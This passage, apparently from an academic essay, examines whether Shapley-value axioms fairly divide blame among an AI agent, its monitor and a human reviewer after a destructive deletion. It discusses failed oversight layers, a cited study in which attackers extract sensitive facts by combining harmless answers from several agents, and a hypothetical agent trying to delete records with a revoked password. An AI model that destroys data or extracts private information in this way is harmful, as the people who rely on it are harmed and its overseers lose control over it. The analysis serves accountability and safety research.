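The directive would probably not help the customer with the deleted records, because it compensates only individuals and covers the destruction of data only if they don't use the data for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted a family's photographs, the makers of the agent and the monitor could both face claims for the full value, while a claim against the reviewer's employer would normally depend on national negligence law. The monitor's maker might still try to rebut the presumption of causation by showing that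 nobody was reading the flags. The directive doesn't define causation, so national courts would have to decide whether that defence succeeds.

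## Where the Shapley axioms fail for safety questions

A court can ignore a formula that gives an unjust answer, but software that assigns blame automatically will apply it every time. Designers of such software often cite the axioms to justify this. Tang and colleagues, who used the Shapley value to trace simulated market crashes to single actions, write that the four axioms guarantee a "unique and fair" attribution. *MACIE* (2025), which describes a method for explaining how groups of AI agents behave, lists the same axioms and treats the result as each agent's fair contribution. A theorem proves that the attribution is unique, but its fairness depends on whether the axioms suit the question, and all four have problems when applied to questions about safety.

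### Blame that does not divide

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Friedenberg and Halpern think this axiom more or less states the task, since dividing a group's blame means handing out all of it. Triantafyllou and colleagues add a practical reason to require it. A method that gives everyone a score of zero explains nothing, but it satisfies almost every other condition they consider.

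In *Collective Responsibility*, Cooper argues that some blame can't be divided among individuals. A stamp collection is old because its stamps are old, but a stew can be delicious although none of its ingredients is delicious alone. Cooper thinks that "responsible" sometimes works like "delicious", and gives the example of a tennis club that had to close. The members paid their subscriptions promptly, the committee tried, and people came to the social events until these proved miserable, but the club lacked team spirit. Cooper finds it reasonable to blame the club for its closure without blaming any member.

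Something similar could happen to the company with the coding agent. Suppose its rules let the agent delete any file more than a year old, the monitor flags only commands of a kind it hasn't seen before, and the reviewer reads every flag. The agent could then delete an old but essential file while all three meet their specifications. If the specifications are the baselines, all three are already at them, so v(N) equals v(∅). Each share is zero, and the shares add up correctly only because the total is also zero.

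Narveson (2002), in *Collective responsibility*, objects that if blame were truly collective, nobody could distribute it justly among the individuals in the group. For an engineered system, we can usually avoid this dispute by adding whoever wrote the three specifications to the list of parties. Unlike the atmosphere of a tennis club, the monitor's criteria for what to flag were chosen by someone.

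Cooper would often disagree with Friedenberg and Halpern about how much total blame a group deserves, regardless of how they would divide it. Friedenberg and Halpern give a group no blame if it had no feasible alternative. Cooper denies that responsibility requires one. In Cooper's view, we may blame a driver whose poor skills and bad nerves made a crash unavoidable, because most drivers would have avoided it.

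A milder problem is harm that even the best conduct might not have prevented. Mu and Najib leave this harm out of the blame. At the snowy junction, for example, they exclude the risk that would have remained if both cars had braked. The shares then add up to v(N) − v(∅) instead of v(N), so the efficiency axiom still holds. But their v(∅) assumes that everyone cooperates as well as possible, which is a stricter standard than reasonable care.

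### Nine reviewers and no check

Efficiency can also discourage worthwhile checks, even when the blame is easy to divide. Suppose a destructive command gets past nine reviewers, any one of whom could have stopped it by checking, and causes a $1 million loss. The loss required the command and all nine failures to check, so each of the ten parties pays an equal share of $100,000. If a check costs $200,000, every reviewer saves money by not checking, whatever the others do. Nobody checks, even though a single $200,000 check would have prevented the $1 million loss.

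Going from three reviewers to five makes the customer less safe because it reduces what each reviewer would owe for the loss. At $250,000 each, the reviewers would rather check than let the loss happen, but at about $167,000 each, they would rather not check.

Lando and Schweizer's argument that the Shapley value encourages care doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that care by everyone is worth its cost. Nine checks would cost $1.8 million to prevent a $1 million loss, and eight of them would be redundant.

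Economists know a more general result of this kind from Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. As Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets it out, the theorem has these conditions:

- At least two people choose how hard to work, and they can adjust their effort by any amount, however small.
- Extra effort by anyone always raises the team's output, smoothly and without increasing returns, and it always costs that person something.
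- Pay can depend only on total output, because nobody can observe anyone else's effort.
- The payments always add up exactly to the output, as the efficiency axiom would require.

Under these conditions, no pay rule can make the best levels of effort stable. Somebody will always gain by working a little less.

The proof starts from the best levels of effort, where a member who slacks just enough to lower output by $1 saves about $1 worth of effort. To deter this, that member's pay has to fall by at least $1. But nobody can tell who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall by that much. In a team of ten, total pay then falls by at least $10 when output has fallen by only $1, so total pay no longer equals output.

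Holmstrom's theorem doesn't strictly apply to the nine reviewers, because each either checks or doesn't, and an investigator can find out who didn't. Defenders of the Shapley value also have a good reply to the theorem, which is that courts observe care all the time because negligence law depends on it. But observing care doesn't prevent the dilution of blame, since the Shapley shares already take full account of who was careless and still assign each reviewer only a tenth.

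Changing the duty does help. If checking is the job of one named reviewer, the other eight are at their baseline when they don't check. The harm then requires only the command and the named reviewer's failure to check, so that reviewer owes $500,000 and has a good reason to spend $200,000. The safety leads in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues had a similar role, although those agents didn't have to pay for any harm.

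The alternative is to give up efficiency. In Border's example, each team member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short. The bonuses total less than the output, so there is always money left over. For the reviewers, one could charge $250,000 after a loss to everyone who didn't check. That raises $2.25 million from the nine who didn't, of which the customer gets $1 million and the public gets the rest. Each reviewer would now rather check than be one of those nine. Holmstrom saw a role for an outsider who administers schemes that don't balance, and a regulator that imposes fines is an obvious candidate. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) mentions another standard solution, repeated play, in which people who expect to work together again sustain good effort through self-enforcing bonuses.

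### Equal contributions, unequal conduct

The Shapley symmetry axiom gives equal shares to any two parties with the same marginal contributions, even if they differ in other ways. Symmetry is hard to reject as a guard against favouritism, but this version requires more than ignoring the parties' names.

Suppose the monitor failed because an engineer forgot to renew a licence, while the reviewer deliberately stopped reading flags, hoping the agent would destroy the records of a customer the reviewer disliked. Both still get 1/6. These equal shares are harmless when planning repairs but absurd when deciding whom to dismiss, for the same reason that the equal split between a data poisoner and a supplier of clean data is absurd.

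Friedenberg and Halpern's version of the axiom works better because it requires only that renaming the parties leave the blame unchanged, and swapping two names also swaps their costs. They also apply the Shapley value to blameworthiness instead of harm, so two reviewers who could have made the same difference at very different costs don't count as equals. The measure can account for what the parties knew through the choice of whose beliefs to use, but it includes only expected effects and costs. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the law may also consider how far someone departed from a legal norm, but leave this for future work.

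Judging people by outcomes can assign more blame to someone who followed the rules than to someone who broke them. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection, both under the speed limit. The second driver ran a stop sign but could not have done anything to avoid the crash. The first driver broke no rule but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. If we compare each driver's conduct with the conduct that would have led to the best outcome, the first driver gets more of the blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues take this objection seriously but think that judging by rules alone also has a drawback, since avoiding a crash may matter more than keeping to the speed limit.

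If each driver is compared with a lawful driver, the first gets no blame for the harm. Neither does the second, if stopping at the sign would not have helped. The second driver still deserves a fine for running the sign, but a method that only divides up the harm cannot assign one.

Giving the worse offender a heavier weight is an unreliable fix, because in overdetermined cases it can lower that party's share. It seems better to keep symmetry for the causal shares and judge fault separately.

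### Carelessness that did no harm

The null player axiom assigns no blame to the company's accountant, who had nothing to do with the agent. It is the least controversial of the four axioms as a rule about who should pay for a loss. But it is weak for safety work because it also assigns no blame to anyone whose carelessness happened to make no difference to the outcome.

If the agent issues the same destructive command but the monitor flags it and the reviewer stops it, the monitor and the reviewer are both at their baselines. No coalition then produces any harm, so all three parties are null players. The agent's share is zero, although it was assigned two-thirds of a $100,000 loss for the same conduct in the earlier case. If oversight stops 99 out of 100 such commands, a company that looks only at Shapley shares of actual losses will ignore 99 warnings.

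Using expected harm fixes much of this. If working oversight misses 5 per cent of destructive commands, v({A}) is $5,000, and the agent gets a share of $5,000 for each one it issues, even if someone stops it. A reviewer who sleeps through a night without any such commands also gets a positive share, because one might have come. This changes the table but not the axiom. However, someone has to estimate the probabilities, and the shares no longer add up to a customer's actual loss.

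Expected harm doesn't account for attempts that could never have succeeded. Suppose the agent tries to delete the records with a password that the company cancelled a week earlier. Because the password no longer works, the attempt adds no actual or expected harm to any coalition. The agent also has no forward responsibility, because it had no power over the outcome. Yet a safety team would find this attempt more alarming than many accidents that did real damage. One could calculate expected harm using the agent's apparent beliefs, as Chockler and Halpern do for blame. The result would give the safety team the evidence it wants about the agent's tendencies, but it would no longer measure a contribution to the outcome.

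### Leaks that combine

A company with many AI agents might score each incident separately and add up each agent's scores at the end of the year. Additivity seems to permit this, since it makes an agent's share of the sum of two harm functions equal the sum of its shares of each.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied incidents for which the yearly total would be badly wrong. In their main example, one company agent reveals the name behind each customer number, another reveals what each number bought, and a third reveals insurance claims. Each answer is harmless alone, but together they show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has been buying equipment to monitor his heart.

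The study used 119 scenarios, some with harmful combinations and some with harmless ones, and gave the attacker a correct plan for which questions to ask. When the defending agents only reasoned step by step before answering, attackers got the sensitive fact in over 60 per cent of the harmful cases. Letting the defenders pool their records of past questions and giving each a veto struck the best balance, blocking 86 to 90 per cent of the sensitive questions while harmless tasks still succeeded 66 to 70 per cent of the time.

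In a simple case, agent P leaks information on Monday and agent Q leaks information on Tuesday, and the leaks do harm only in combination. Investigators who look at each day separately find no harm and give each agent a score of 0, so both yearly totals are 0. An investigator who looks at both days together gives each agent 1/2.

This example does not strictly contradict additivity. The axiom is about the sum of two harm functions, and the harm from both leaks together is not the sum of the harms from each. The mistake is to assume that it is, and nobody can check that assumption by examining incidents one at a time. The axiom therefore gives little support to a system that adds up separate scores.

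An agent's shares for two harms can fail to add up to its share for "either harm", even when the two never occur together. Suppose a clerk sends a private file to a service that can only erase it or publish it, and the service erases it. If the harm is "erased or published", sending the file guaranteed it, so the clerk gets a share of 1. If the harm is "erased", the service could have published the file instead, so the clerk and the service get 1/2 each. If the harm is "published", it didn't happen, so both get 0. The clerk's separate shares add up to 1/2, not 1. Mu and Najib state that shares add up exactly when two outcomes exclude each other and are avoidable. Both conditions hold here, but in their proof they overlook that the conduct that best avoids one outcome may bring about the other.

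Dropping additivity changes very little, because Young's theorem derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, without additivity. To avoid the Shapley value, one would also have to drop strong monotonicity, and then an agent's charge could unfairly change even if its own conduct did not. Suppose two agents working independently do $60,000 and $40,000 of harm, and we charge everyone who did any harm an equal amount. The first agent pays $50,000. If the second had done no harm, the first would have paid $60,000 for the same conduct.

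Additivity also has a milder form. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) proves that the axioms still determine the Shapley value when additivity is required only for the harm function in dispute, its versions with some parties left out, and the sums and differences of these. An investigator can therefore use the Shapley value for one incident without assuming anything about how separate incidents combine.

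### More blame for the safer choice

The objections so far each concern one axiom. Triantafyllou and colleagues found a conflict between several axioms and a condition that safety engineers would strongly want, which they call performance monotonicity. It requires that a party's blame not rise if that party switches to conduct that leads to an equal or better result and nobody else changes.

Suppose an overseer can either trust an AI agent or shut it down. If the overseer trusts the agent, the team earns 10 when the agent behaves and 0 when it misbehaves. If the overseer shuts it down, the team earns 2 either way. The agent misbehaves, so shutting it down is the better choice.

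Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the gap between the best possible result, here 10, and the actual one. For each group, they calculate how much its members could have improved the result while everyone else carried on as before:

| Who could have acted differently | Possible gain if the overseer trusted the agent | Possible gain if the overseer shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer only | 2 | 0 |
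| Agent only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 8 |

If the overseer trusted the agent, the overseer's Shapley value is ½ × 2 + ½ × (10 − 10) = 1, and the agent's is 9. If the overseer shut the agent down, each gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4. The overseer therefore gets four times as much blame for shutting the agent down as for trusting it, even though the shutdown limited the damage.

This is because the agent's conduct alone has no effect when the agent is shut down. Neither party could then have improved the outcome alone, so they split the remaining gap equally. When the overseer trusts the agent, the agent causes almost all of the gap.

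One could treat the 8 as a lost benefit rather than a harm, and count only results worse than a shutdown. The overseer's blame would then be 0 for shutting the agent down and 1 for trusting it, which is the right order. But an overseer who shut down every agent, including the well-behaved ones, would never get any blame either. A hospital would object to that if its staff switched off a useful diagnostic system.

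Choosing a different formula doesn't remove the conflict either. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and performance monotonicity together. Their proof needs just two agents, each of which picks 0, 1 or 2, with these team payoffs:

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
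| Agent 1 picks 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 picks 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose a method does satisfy all four conditions, and agent 2 picks 0.

1. If agent 1 also picks 0, the team gets 0 and falls short by 2. Either agent could have closed the whole gap by picking 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets 1.
2. If agent 1 picks 1 instead, the team gets 0.9 and falls short by 1.1. Agent 2 now makes no difference in any group, because every entry in that row is 0.9. By the null player axiom it gets 0, and by efficiency agent 1 gets 1.1.
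3. Agent 1 did better in the second case than in the first, so performance monotonicity forbids its blame to rise from 1 to 1.1. This is a contradiction.

The rise is only 0.1 because of the numbers chosen for the example. If we replace every 0.9 with 0.1, the proof still works, and a small improvement by agent 1 raises its blame from 1 to 1.9.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested this in a simulation that resembles human oversight. One agent moves across a grid of 64 cells, some of which carry heavy penalties. A second agent can override any move with a better one, for a small penalty, and decides when to do so by predicting what the first agent will do. The researchers varied the accuracy of these predictions. A method that encourages good performance should give the second agent the least blame when its predictions are right. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not, so an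 overseer that cared only about minimizing its blame would sometimes have done better with less accurate predictions. This simple simulation, which ran on a laptop in a few minutes, shows that the effect occurs outside a hand-picked table, but not how often it would arise with real systems.

### Average participation

To keep some protection for good performance, Triantafyllou and colleagues weaken efficiency. Their method, average participation, takes every group of parties and works out how much that group could have improved the result. It splits this amount equally among the members who aren't null players, and then averages over all the groups:

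βᵢ = [1/(2ⁿ − 1)] × Σ Δ(T)/p(T)

The sum covers every group T that includes party i. Δ(T) is the improvement the group could have made, and p(T) is the number of its members who make a difference to at least one group. Null players, who make no difference to any group, get 0.

For the overseer, this gives (2 + 10/2)/3 = 7/3 for trusting the agent and (0 + 8/2)/3 = 4/3 for shutting it down. A simpler alternative, marginal contribution, charges each party only what it could have gained alone:

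| Method | Overseer's blame for trusting | Overseer's blame for shutting down | Total blame after trusting (gap of 10) | Total blame after shutting down (gap of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Marginal contribution | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average participation | 7/3 | 4/3 | 22/3 | 8/3 |

Marginal contribution fully satisfies performance monotonicity, but it can assign too much blame in total or none at all. Average participation never assigns more than the total. In the grid simulation, both methods assigned the second agent the least blame when its predictions were correct.

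The deleted records are the clearest example of what average participation gives up. The agent gets 1/3, and the monitor and the reviewer get 4/21 each, which add up to only 5/7. On a $100,000 loss, the customer would be left about $28,600 short. The agent's share is only half its Shapley value, because the method gives each member of a group an equal share of what the group could have done, even when the agent could have done it alone.

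The shortfall grows as the parties need to coordinate more. In the simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues where four agents all made the wrong moves, average participation assigned less blame as more of them had to switch. When all four had to, only one of the fifteen possible groups could have improved the result, so the formula assigns just 1/15 of the total. This is a serious drawback for safety because layers of oversight tend to produce failures that take several simultaneous repairs.

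Average participation's protection for good performance is also incomplete. Triantafyllou and colleagues guarantee it only when the change in conduct doesn't alter which parties are null players, and in the two-agent proof it does. With 0.9 in the table, agent 1's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 when it does better, as it should. With 0.1 in the table, its blame rises from 1 to 1.27. Average participation therefore makes this perverse result less common but doesn't rule it out.

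Marginal contribution might be preferable for setting penalties in training, where the aim is to improve agents' behavior, even though its totals are erratic. But it gives no signal when several agents have to change together, so it would not have changed how the monitor or the reviewer behaved.

### When the evidence is incomplete

All these calculations assume that investigators know what everyone did. Often they don't, and a best guess can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this rule, no party may get more blame than it would if the investigators knew the facts.

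To satisfy it, investigators list every version of events that fits the evidence, calculate a party's share under each, and assign that party the lowest. They do this separately for every party. Suppose nobody can establish whether the reviewer was reading flags on the day the records disappeared:

| Version of events | Agent | Monitor | Reviewer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer was reading flags | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
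| The reviewer was not reading flags | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Lowest share for each party | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |

One-third of the loss is now assigned to no one. Each party benefits from a different version of events, and the two versions contradict each other.

In the simulations, using a best guess in the Shapley formula typically gave some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Choosing the version of events with the smallest total gap kept the total blame from being too high, but an individual could still get too much. The Blackstone rule never gave anyone too much blame, and it assigned less and less as the evidence got worse. Average participation stayed closer to its full-information results than the Shapley value did, though it also assigned less blame to begin with.

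Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that too little blame also does harm, because it weakens the incentive to behave well. With AI systems, the party that keeps the logs often controls how much uncertainty there is, so under the Blackstone rule a reviewer's employer could lower its share of the blame by recording less. Under the Restatement's rule, a negligent defendant must supply the evidence for dividing the damage, so missing records count against it, which is harsh on an honest defendant whose logs were lost. The Blackstone rule is easier to defend for a human reviewer facing dismissal, who probably had no say in what the company recorded.
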